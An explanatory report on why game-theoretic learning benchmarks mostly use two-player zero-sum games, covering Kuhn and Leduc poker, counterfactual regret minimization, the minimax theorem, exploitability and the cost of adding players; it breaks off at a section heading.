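# Why most game-theoretic learning benchmarks stop at two players, and what changes with three or more

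## What is being measured when a program learns a game?

Game-theoretic learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act when the result also depends on what other players do. Researchers test their methods on games because games have exact rules and a definite score, and can be repeated as often as needed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) repeats John McCarthy's description of games as the "fruit flies" of the field, and adds that a substantial body of research used only poker. Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players cannot see everything that has happened, because they hide their cards from each other.

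Most of these test games have two players with directly opposed interests. Knowing what a learning program produces and how researchers measure the quality of that output helps explain why.

### A game with three cards

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, is small enough to work through by hand. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each pay one chip into the pot (the ante) and receive one card, and the last card stays face down. The first player either checks, betting nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player must either fold, giving up the pot, or call, matching the chip. After a check, the second player may check or bet, and if they bet, the first player must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card takes the pot. The winner gains two chips from the loser if a bet was called, and one chip otherwise.

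The game tree is a diagram of every way a hand can go. It starts with the deal, which has six possible outcomes, and branches wherever a player has a choice. The betting can go five ways after each deal, so the tree has 30 endings, each with a payoff for both players. It also has 24 points where a player must act.

A player with the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King. Those two positions form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart and so must treat alike. The 24 decision points of Kuhn poker pair up into 12 information sets, six for each player. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. Every choice in Kuhn poker is between two actions, so six numbers describe a strategy completely. A learning program's final output is a strategy profile, which consists of one strategy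 for each player, or twelve numbers in Kuhn poker.

We can test a profile by checking whether either player could earn more by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Suppose both players are honest, meaning they bet or call only with the King. Over the six possible deals, each player wins one chip three times and loses one chip three times, so both average zero. The first player can improve on this by betting with the Jack. Checking with the Jack loses one chip whatever the opponent has. Betting loses two chips to a King but wins one from a Queen, because an honest player folds the Queen, so the average loss falls to half a chip. No other change helps. Bluffing with the Jack is thus part of a best response, the strategy that earns a player the most against fixed strategies of the others. It raises the first player's average from zero to one sixth of a chip per hand, and this increase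 is the first player's best-response gain.

The second player can gain more. An honest first player who checks does not have the King and will fold to any bet, so the second player should bet the Jack too. This turns a loss of one chip into a win of one chip in one deal out of six, a gain of a third of a chip per hand. (The average of the two gains, a quarter of a chip, is the profile's exploitability, the usual measure in two-player zero-sum games.)

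A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's best-response gain is zero, meaning no player can improve by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker has infinitely many, and in one of them the first player always checks. The second player then always bets with a King and bets with a Jack one time in three. If the first player has the Queen and faces a bet, the second player has the King three times out of four, so calling loses one chip on average, the same as folding. The first player always calls with a King and calls with a Queen one time in three, so the second player loses one chip on average with a Jack, whether bluffing or checking. If the first player did bet, the second player would always call with a King and call with a Queen one time in three.

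The first player still loses an eighteenth of a chip per hand in this equilibrium, only because it has to act first. Chips won and best-response gain are different measurements. The honest first player breaks even against an honest opponent but could win more by changing strategy, while the equilibrium first player loses slightly and cannot improve its result by changing strategy.

The same test extends to any number of players. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) applied it to three in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*. They held two strategies fixed, computed a best response for the remaining seat, and recorded how much more it won, then repeated this for every seat.

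### Players, payoffs and teams

Kuhn poker is a zero-sum game because the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A game whose payoffs always add up to some other constant is strategically the same, since subtracting the constant doesn't change anyone's best choice. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so two players may both gain or both lose. The standard two-player example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a cooperative game all players receive the same payoff. An example is Hanabi, a card game for two to five people who see everyone's cards except their own. OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms, divides games by payoff into these three types.

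In this report, a multiplayer game has three or more players who each choose their own strategy. Such a game can still be zero-sum, as three-player poker is, though a chip that one player loses may go to either of the others.

A match between many people can still be a two-player game in game-theoretic terms. In the video games Dota 2 and League of Legends, two teams of five fight each other. Teammates win and lose together, so their interests don't conflict. If a single decision-maker controls all five characters on a side, the team's plan becomes one very large strategy, and the match has two players with opposed payoffs. In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) accordingly class both games as mostly similar to two-player zero-sum games.

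Merging a team into one player is exact only if its members can pool what they know. In bridge, which is played by two pairs, partners may not look at each other's cards, so a single player holding both hands would know more than either partner does. The three-seat card game Dou Dizhu, in which one player faces a team of two, raises the same problem. Even so, a game between two teams is mostly a two-player game, so success at a ten-person team video game is weak evidence about games in which ten people each play for themselves.

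### Kuhn and Leduc poker with a third player

Abou Risk and Szafron extended Kuhn poker to three players by adding a fourth card and keeping the stakes the same. Each player antes one chip, and each hand still allows only one bet, of one chip. The players act in turn, and once somebody bets, each of the others must fold or call, including those who checked earlier. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a sample hand in which the first, second and third players hold the Queen, King and Ace respectively. The first two check, the third bets, the first folds and the second calls. The third player wins the pot of five chips, for a profit of three, while the first player loses one chip and the second loses two.

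The tree grows to 24 deals and 601 nodes, 312 of them endings. An information set contains six positions instead of two, because the two opponents can hold two of the three unseen cards in six ways. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a full profile with 48 probabilities, because each of the three players can face four betting situations with each of four cards.

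Leduc poker adds a second betting round, a shared card, raises and split pots to Kuhn poker. The two-player deck has three ranks in two suits. Each player antes one chip and receives a private card, and a first round of betting follows in steps of two chips. The dealer then turns up one public card, and a second round follows in steps of four. Each round allows at most two bets, counting a raise as a bet. A player whose card matches the public card's rank wins with a pair. Otherwise the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot. For three players, Abou Risk and Szafron added a fourth rank, making eight cards, and kept the other rules.

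In the Google DeepMind study *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) counted the information sets of all four games by going through each game's complete tree.

| Game | Deck | Betting | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, two players | 3 cards | one round, one bet of 1 chip | 12 |
| Kuhn, three players | 4 cards | one round, one bet of 1 chip | 48 |
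| Leduc, two players | 6 cards (3 ranks, 2 suits) | two rounds, bets of 2 then 4 chips | 936 |
| Leduc, three players | 8 cards (4 ranks, 2 suits) | two rounds, bets of 2 then 4 chips | 25,800 |

The names do not fully determine the rules. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses Leduc decks with three cards of each rank, and *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) varies the ranks, suits and number of bets. Two results on "three-player Leduc" may therefore involve games of quite different sizes. The three-player versions are also easy to overlook because OpenSpiel's *Available games* lists Kuhn and Leduc as two-player games, although the software loads a three-player Leduc on request.

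### Learning from regret

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. It uses its current strategy for every player, adjusts the strategy based on the result, and repeats. This requires no human examples, but it requires a rule for adjusting the strategy.

One such rule uses regret, which measures how much better a player would have done with the best fixed alternative in hindsight. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, tracks regret separately at each information set. Farina (2023) describes it in *Scalability-enhancing techniques* as a tree of small learners, one per decision point. Basic CFR repeats four steps.

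1. **Play.** All players use their current strategies, which at the start usually give every action the same probability. The program computes the expected payoffs by going through the tree.
2. **Compare.** At each information set, the program asks what each action would have earned there and subtracts what the current mix of actions earned. It weights the difference by how likely chance and the other players were to bring the game to that point, and adds the result to a running total for that action.
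3. **Shift.** The next strategy favours the actions with positive totals, in proportion to their size, and drops the rest. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely.
4. **Average.** The program adds the current strategy to a running average, giving it more weight at information sets that the player's own choices make likely.

The third step has the name regret matching. If *R(a)* is the total for action *a* at some information set, the probability of *a* in the next round is

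$$\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R(b),0)}$$

where the sum runs over all actions *b* available there. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of three quarters, one quarter and zero.

The honest Kuhn players show why the fourth step matters. With the Jack, the first player loses one chip by checking and half a chip on average by betting, so the regret for not betting is positive, and after one round of regret matching this player bets every Jack. If the first player also keeps betting every King, a bet is equally likely to come from either card. A second player with the Queen then breaks even on average by calling but loses a chip by folding, so regret for not calling builds up. Once the second player always calls with the Queen, betting the Jack loses two chips every time, so regret for not checking builds up and the first player moves back towards checking. The current strategies can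 keep cycling like this for a long time.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) outputs the average strategy over all rounds, which approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The same procedure runs with any number of players, but with more than two, low regret for everyone guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution of play, possibly correlated, that no player gains by abandoning before play begins.

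### The parts of a benchmark

To compare learning methods, a benchmark needs a set of games, a metric, a protocol (how long each method runs, from what starting point, with what information) and baselines, the established methods that a new one has to beat.

Li and colleagues' study shows all of these. The researchers had a large language model rewrite the code for CFR's second, third and fourth steps, kept the versions that scored well, and compared the best one with seven existing CFR variants. They measured the average best-response gain over all players after 1,000 rounds, computed exactly from the full game tree. The search could tune its code on four games and had no access to the other fourteen. The new algorithm had the lowest average gain on 15 of the 18 games.

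When the researchers removed one component of the method at a time, they found that two components were valuable on the four tuning games but nearly worthless on the others. Results from the tuning games alone would have overstated the method's skill, because its performance there came partly from fitting those games.

Other benchmarks use a different metric. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which used three-player Kuhn poker for several years, scores programs by playing them against one another. This works for games far too large to compute an exact best response, but a program's score depends on which other programs entered.

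The choice of games matters as much as the metric. Li and colleagues chose eighteen games to vary the size, the kind of decision, what players can observe and the number of players. Fifteen are for two players. The other three are three-player Kuhn poker, four-player Kuhn poker and three-player Leduc poker.

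## Why are two-player zero-sum games so convenient as benchmarks?

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players prepare for the worst possible opponent, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Because of this theorem, self-play can provably reach the equilibrium, and a single number measures how far a program is from it.

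### The minimax theorem

Daskalakis, Cai and Panigrahi (2010), in *Topics in Algorithmic Game Theory*, give the example of an election in which two candidates each pick one of two campaign themes. The payoff is the first candidate's gain in millions of voters, which is also the second candidate's loss.

| | Second candidate: morality | Second candidate: tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate: economy | 3 | −1 |
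| First candidate: society | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the first candidate must announce a strategy, and the second then chooses the best reply. If the first candidate picks the economy with probability *p*, the first candidate's expected gain is 5*p* − 2 against morality and 1 − 2*p* against tax cuts, and the second candidate will choose the reply that makes it smaller. An even split guarantees an expected gain of only zero, because the second candidate can reply with tax cuts. The best strategy to announce makes both replies equally good for the second candidate, which happens at *p* = 3/7 and guarantees the first an expected gain of 1/7.

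If the second candidate has to announce first instead, the same reasoning leads them to choose morality with probability 2/7, which limits the first candidate's gain to 1/7. The two guarantees are equal, so neither candidate loses anything by announcing first.

Under the minimax theorem this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let *x* and *y* be the two players' strategies and *u*(*x*, *y*) the first player's expected payoff. Then

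$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v$$

The left side is the highest payoff that the first player can guarantee, and the middle is the lowest limit that the second player can impose on that payoff. The value of the game is *v*, which is 1/7 in the election, zero in rock-paper-scissors and −1/18 in Kuhn poker. The theorem requires that players be able to randomise. If the candidates had to commit to a single theme, the first could guarantee only −1, while the second could only limit the first to 1.

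*2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) shows that the pairs of strategies that achieve these two guarantees are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. All equilibria therefore have the same value.

### Equilibrium strategies that can be mixed and matched

Suppose a game has two equilibria, and the first player uses a strategy from one while the second player uses a strategy from the other. The first player's strategy guarantees at least *v*, and the second player's allows at most *v*. The payoff must therefore be exactly *v*, and neither player can improve on it alone, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues call this result "Anything Goes".

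Many games that are not zero-sum lack this property. In another of their examples, two friends want to spend an afternoon together, but one prefers the theatre and the other prefers football. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the theatre, and another for both to go to football. If each friend follows a different equilibrium, they spend the afternoon apart and both get nothing. A program that has learned a two-player zero-sum equilibrium doesn't have this problem, since its strategy works whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned. (A third player can remove this property even if payoffs still add up to zero.)

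An equilibrium strategy limits the program's average losses even if the opponent doesn't play one. In Kuhn poker, it loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average in the first seat and wins at least 1/18 in the second. If the players alternate seats, the program at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who has studied its strategy. The lecture notes for MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2024) link this guarantee to the use of Nash equilibrium as the goal for programs that play chess, Go and poker against professionals.

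We can also compute the equilibrium efficiently. The first candidate has to maximise a guaranteed gain subject to linear constraints, which is a linear program. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

For a card game, writing out the table is the harder part, because it needs a row for every complete plan. A Kuhn poker player has two choices at each of six information sets, which makes 64 plans, and each further information set at least doubles that number. The sequence form avoids the table by assigning probabilities to a player's sequences of actions. A Kuhn player has only 13 of these, including the empty sequence before the first action. In the 1990s, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used this form to write linear programs that grow in proportion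 to the size of the game tree, provided that players never forget what they have seen and done.

### Why low regret is enough

Self-play methods such as CFR don't solve a linear program. They rely on a short argument that connects regret with equilibrium.

Suppose two programs have played many rounds. Let *ū* be the first player's average payoff, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the players' average strategies. Suppose also that each player's average regret is at most a small number *ε*. No fixed strategy would then have earned the first player more than *ū* + *ε* per round. A fixed strategy's average result against all of the opponent's past strategies equals its result against their average *ȳ*, so

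$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \;\le\; \bar u+\varepsilon$$

The second player wants the payoff to be low, so the same reasoning gives

$$\min_y u(\bar x,y) \;\ge\; \bar u-\varepsilon$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *ū*:

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y) \;\le\; 2\varepsilon$$

The left side is the sum of the two players' best-response gains when both use their average strategies. Neither gain can be negative, so neither can exceed 2*ε*, and the average strategies are close to an equilibrium. The argument works because *ū* is one player's payoff and the other's loss, so it cancels.

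Neither program has to know what an equilibrium looks like or coordinate with the other. The argument also applies to CFR, because Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed that reducing regret at each information set also reduces regret for the whole game.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a pair of strategies *x* and *y*, the average of the two players' best-response gains, is

$$\text{exploitability}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')}{2}$$

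The players' current payoff does not appear because it cancels, just as *ū* did. If the program alternates seats, exploitability is the amount per game that a worst-case opponent would win from it. In poker, this opponent would know how the program acts with every possible hand but not which hand the program holds, as Samuel Sokota, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*.

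In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. If both players choose each action a third of the time, any reply to either player's strategy scores zero on average. Both terms in the formula are then zero, so the exploitability is zero.

Now suppose both players choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average of 1/4. The first term of the formula is 1/4 and the second is −1/4, so the exploitability is

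$$\frac{\tfrac14-(-\tfrac14)}{2}=\tfrac14$$

If both players always chose rock, the exploitability would be 1, the highest possible in this game.

The biased strategy breaks even against uniform play, as every strategy does, so a match between the two would end roughly level however long it lasted and would not reveal the flaw. Exploitability reveals it because it is measured against the most damaging opponent.

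### Exact scores for games with billions of states

Calculating exact exploitability requires computing a best response across the whole game. Until recently, few researchers could do this for games much larger than Leduc poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier papers, most of which measured exact exploitability on Leduc.

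Rudolph and colleagues object to relying on such small games. A program meets the same few situations repeatedly in training, so it succeeds by learning nearly exact probabilities for each. In a large game, the program has to play well even though most situations it meets are new to it.

The usual alternative was to have programs play each other in large games. The results can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Different papers also used different opponents, so their results cannot be compared directly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that testing against a fixed set of opponents can reward a program that exploits their particular weaknesses but has serious weaknesses of its own.

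Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote exp-a-spiel, software that computes exact exploitability for five larger games. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making rising claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one challenges the other's claim. The remaining games are versions of tic-tac-toe and nine-cell Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

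| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

These games have about 6,000 to 29,000 times as many information sets as Leduc. The software can handle them because the sequence form is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game tree. In a two-player game, the sequence form also makes the expected payoff a product of one vector per player and a payoff matrix.

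The program converts both strategies into vectors. It then calculates what each player's possible action sequences would earn against the other player's vector, generating parts of the matrix as needed instead of storing all of it. Finally, it works backwards from the last decisions, picking the best action at each information set. This takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. OpenSpiel's best-response code ran out of memory on all five games on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

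### Testing seven algorithms

The researchers used the new scores to test the common belief that policy gradient methods are unsuitable for games with hidden information. These methods train a neural network in small steps, making an action more likely when it leads to better results than expected. Many researchers doubted them because each player's best strategy shifts as the other learns, so both can end up cycling through strategies without settling on one.

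The study compared three general-purpose policy gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, with four algorithms built on ideas from game theory:

- **NFSP** learns a best response to the average of its own past strategies.
- **PSRO** collects strategies, finds an equilibrium among them, learns a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the collection.
- **ESCHER** adapts CFR to neural networks.
- **R-NaD** pulls the current strategy towards a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time.

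The general-purpose methods can also avoid going in circles, because they reward a strategy for staying somewhat random and limit how much it can change in one step. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used poor settings for these methods.

They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each game, with three runs per combination. They then reran the best five combinations ten times each with new random seeds, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each, which took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

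None of the four game-theoretic algorithms outperformed the general-purpose methods, which all scored about the same. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases. PSRO did poorly in most games and ESCHER in all of them. Direct matches gave similar results. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, for instance, MMD won an average of 0.30 points per game against NFSP and 0.40 against PSRO, with the players alternating seats.

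The comparison is about which networks learn fastest, and even the better ones were still far from equilibrium. When the researchers tested their version of MMD on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, an opponent trained to attack it won about 0.14 points per game after 10 million steps. A variant of CFR reached an exploitability below 0.001 in 512 rounds, but it goes through the whole game, which is possible only because the game is still small enough.

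Rudolph and colleagues say they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble each other, and the ranking of the algorithms still varied somewhat across the five. They tested only one version each of fictitious play (the basis of NFSP), PSRO and neural CFR, although dozens of variants exist. Early trials suggested that all seven algorithms keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might have helped the losing ones, as might other settings. The researchers had expected those algorithms to lose, so they published their tuning details for others to check.

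These games also have weaknesses. In classical Dark Hex, the first player can win every time by following a fixed list of cells to try, without needing to bluff or randomise. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out that such benchmarks require little exploration, meaning a program rarely has to search through long stretches of play before finding a reward.

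Even so, a shared exact score has let researchers build on the results. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used three of the five games. They tuned existing policy gradient methods and beat the scores that Rudolph and colleagues had reported for them. Their new method then reduced exploitability further, by more than 15%. Good players in these games keep randomising, so the method evaluates an action by averaging over the moves that could follow instead of relying on the ones that happened to occur.

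When a game is too large for exact calculation, researchers have to estimate how exploitable a strategy is. *NashPG* (2025) used exp-a-spiel for the two abrupt games, but in larger games it trained a new opponent to attack the finished strategy. If that opponent misses the best attack, the strategy looks safer than it is.

### Limits of exploitability

A program with zero exploitability is safe against every opponent, but it may win much less than it could against a weak one. Etessami asks students whether they would still play a minimax strategy if they were sure the opponent was an idiot. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play averages zero against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every game. But two players who always play paper have an exploitability of 1.

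Poker has the same problem. In the Kuhn equilibrium described earlier, the first player always checks, and calls a bet with a Queen one time in three. Suppose a careless first player calls with the Queen every time. The equilibrium second player still wins only 1/18 of a chip per hand, but could win 1/6, three times as much, by never bluffing with the Jack. Exploitability doesn't measure this gain, and it rises when the second player stops bluffing, because a different first player could take advantage of an opponent who never bluffs.

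Exploitability also doesn't distinguish between equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with a Jack anywhere from never to one time in three and still be in equilibrium, provided the rest of the strategy matches. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, found that the equilibrium reached depends on the algorithm. R-NaD ended up bluffing about 18% of the time, and CFR⁺ about 7%. In all 162 randomly generated games where both methods converged, R-NaD found the most random equilibrium available, while CFR⁺ settled on a less random one in 94% of them. However, R-NaD's choice shifted when Leal started it from a non-uniform strategy.

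This makes no difference against a perfect opponent, since every equilibrium has the same value. It can matter against opponents who fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's strategy did at least as well as the one from CFR⁺ against every such opponent that Leal tried, and the largest difference was 0.018 chips per hand. Leal considers this small, although it is about a third of what the first player loses per hand in equilibrium (1/18 of a chip). In two simpler games without hidden cards, neither strategy was better against all opponents. Kuhn was the only poker game in the study, so the size of the effect in larger card games is unknown.

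## What practical reasons keep benchmarks at two players?

Researchers stay with two-player games for practical as well as theoretical reasons. Software, published scores, computing time and the history of the field all favour them.

### How many games are there to choose from?

OpenSpiel's list of available games has 75 entries, and almost all of them include the number of players. The table sorts the entries by that number and shows how many are labeled "imperfect information". The list is undated, but the library's manual, *open_spiel Documentation* (2026), is dated May 22, 2026.

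| Players allowed | Games | Labelled imperfect-information |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 42 | 21 |
| Two, or more than two | 12 | 6 |
| Only three or more | 9 | 9 |
| One | 8 | 2 |
| Mean-field (one player stands for a large crowd) | 2 | 0 |
| Not stated | 2 | – |

There are twice as many games for exactly two players as games that three or more can play. The count is a little rough because it includes Kuhn and Leduc poker as two-player games, although the code accepts more players. But four of the nine games that need at least three players (bridge, Euchre, Dou Dizhu and Skat) are contests between two sides, so they are mostly two-player games in the sense explained earlier.

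The imbalance is smaller among games with hidden information, at 21 to 15. Ready-made multiplayer games with hidden cards or bids are available, but few papers use them.

### What do papers test on?

Rudolph and colleagues tabulated the test games used in 24 earlier papers on learning in hidden-information games. Leduc poker appears in 21 of them, and only one entry mentions a game with more than two players. The table covers methods built mainly for two-player zero-sum games, so it somewhat overstates how rare larger games are in benchmarks.

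More recent work looks similar. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a program to recognise and exploit an opponent's habits. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of new card games for testing language models. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) is an exception because it studies multiplayer play itself. The table lists these three papers with four studies from earlier sections. The seven are not a random sample.

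| Study | Test games | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Liar's Dice, and tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves | 2 |
| Fan and Farina | three of the same five games | 2 |
| *Data-Augmented Game Starts* | Kuhn poker, Goofspiel and one purpose-built game | 2 |
| Caen and colleagues | Leduc poker | 2 |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | 50 generated betting games | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 18 games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker | 2 in fifteen games, 3 or 4 in the rest |
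| Li and Huang | Kuhn and Leduc poker, and random small games | 3 to 6 |

Caen and colleagues say they chose Leduc poker because they can compute exact best responses in it. Their method needs these both during training and for the final score. The program learns by imitating the best response to each practice opponent, and the opponent's exploitability determines how far the program may stray from equilibrium play. They note that computing exact best responses is infeasible in Texas Hold'em, the poker game that most professionals play.

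### Two new suites that stayed at two

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* deals with video games such as StarCraft and Counter-Strike. Players make a few strategic choices, separated by long stretches of skilled movement. A learning program may never find these choices because it cannot yet carry out the movements that lead to them. Exact exploitability is impossible to compute in games this large, so the researchers built small games with the same exploration problem.

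They started from Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid their own cards to win other cards. They then replaced every decision with a walk across a grid. To bet in Kuhn poker, for example, the player must reach the square for betting before time runs out. A player who fails forfeits the game and gets a lower score than any normal result would give.

The score stays exact because the players cannot see or obstruct each other while walking. For each information set, the researchers calculate the probability that the program ends up on each square. These probabilities form an ordinary strategy for the original card game with a forfeit option added, and the researchers compute the strategy's exploitability in that game.

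In the hardest version, each walk takes 20 steps with no time to spare. Ordinary self-play learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, where its exploitability stayed near 6. Exploitability kept falling when some or all training games started from positions in the middle of 1,000 recorded games, in which the players bid at random but walked correctly.

According to the paper, the suite is meant to provide long games whose exploitability can still be computed. OpenSpiel's Goofspiel supports up to ten players, so using two was a choice. The forfeit rule would need more thought with three players, because it credits the forfeiter's loss to the only opponent, and each player would then have two opponents.

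In *GENSTRAT*, which has a different purpose, Shadarevian and colleagues list three problems with testing language models on a fixed set of games. The best models eventually all score near the top. Well-known games probably appear in the training data, so a model may remember the solution. A fixed set also does not show how performance changes as the game changes.

Their generator therefore produces new two-player zero-sum betting games by varying the deck, the hands, the order of betting, and extra phases such as auctions or peeking at a card. It discards games that are too long or too lopsided, such as those where one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals under random play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve language models then played over 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per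 game above the average model, and Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 below.

None of the three problems depends on the number of players, and the paper leaves multiplayer games to future work. But several parts of the design do depend on having two. The models play each deal twice with the seats swapped, so neither benefits from a better seat and a single chip margin describes the result. The researchers also solved 27 of the games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five strongest models broke even to within the margin of error, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Breaking even is a meaningful standard because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value.

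### Each extra player multiplies the work

Kuhn poker shows how quickly a game grows. With *n* players and *n* + 1 cards, there are (*n* + 1)! possible deals. After each deal, either everyone checks, or one of the *n* players bets and each of the other *n* − 1 folds or calls. The number of endings is therefore

$$(n+1)!\,\left(1+n\,2^{\,n-1}\right)$$

For three players this gives 24 × 13 = 312. The last column of the table shows how long Li and Huang took to compute every player's exact best-response gain.

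| Players | Deals | Information sets | Endings | Exact evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 30 | not timed |
| 3 | 24 | 48 | 312 | about 0.004 seconds |
| 4 | 120 | 160 | 3,960 | 0.05–0.06 seconds |
| 5 | 720 | 480 | 58,320 | 1.1–1.4 seconds |
| 6 | 5,040 | 1,344 | 972,720 | 24–32 seconds |

Going from three players to six makes the evaluation roughly 7,000 times slower, although a complete strategy profile grows only 28-fold, from 48 probabilities to 1,344. The extra work comes from the hidden cards. A player who sees one card of seven has to allow for 720 possible deals to the other five players, compared with six in the three-player game. The program must also repeat the calculation for every seat.

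Evaluating six-player Kuhn once takes only half a minute, but Kuhn is the smallest poker game in common use, and larger studies need many evaluations. Rudolph and colleagues' comparison included 7,000 training runs. Scoring each run once would take about 58 hours in total for six-player Kuhn and about half a minute in total for the three-player game. Adding players slows down finding strategies even more than evaluating them. In Li and Huang's tests, recomputing one part of a strategy took a third of a second with three players and almost three hours with six.

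Exact scoring takes an extra step when the player is a neural network. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of learning in zero-sum games, first queries the trained network at every information set, then works through the full game tree. In multiplayer games too large for this, researchers would have to train a separate attacker for each seat, or at least for each seat that differs from the others.

Small three-player games can still be quick to evaluate. Li and Huang's timings imply that an exact evaluation of three-player Leduc takes about half a second. The computation required is therefore a good explanation for the lack of large multiplayer benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why so many papers leave out the small ones.

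### Software and published scores

Rudolph and colleagues' program computes a best response for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which has almost 20 billion positions, in 27 seconds. Li and Huang needed about as long for six-player Kuhn poker, which has about 1.9 million positions. The two teams used different software and possibly different machines, so the comparison is rough, but specialised code probably accounts for much of the difference in speed.

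Rudolph and colleagues' timings show how much such code can help. In Liar's Dice with two four-sided dice per player, OpenSpiel's general routine took 527 seconds and theirs took 0.45. OpenSpiel's developers say they prefer simple reference code to fully optimised code because the library should be easy to read and extend.

The faster program covers only two-player games. With a third player, its payoff matrix would become a much larger array with three indices. Finding one player's best response is still a linear problem once the other two strategies are fixed, so similar code for three players is possible, but someone would have to write it.

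Learning algorithms can have the same restriction. OpenSpiel includes a version of AlphaZero, the self-play method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. According to the manual, this version's models "can play any 2-player game". Other tools work with more players, such as a ranking method that the manual demonstrates on programs that play three-player Kuhn poker.

Researchers also need existing results to compare a new method against. When Rudolph and colleagues chose their five games, they found no exploitability scores for the established algorithms, so they had to run all of them. Fan and Farina could then compare their method with published numbers. A researcher who picks an unusual three-player game has to run the rival methods too, and readers may suspect that the researcher tuned them less carefully than the new one.

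Two-player poker has an especially strong reference point. Sonawane and Chheda (2024), in *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker*, report that a variant of CFR nearly solved heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand against its strategy. Li and Huang point out that no multiplayer poker game of this kind has a comparable solution.

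Even a small reference solution is useful. Caen and colleagues ran CFR on Leduc for a million rounds and used the result in three ways. Their program first learned to imitate it and later had to exceed its winnings. The researchers also distorted it to make opponents for the program to train against.

### The inheritance from board games

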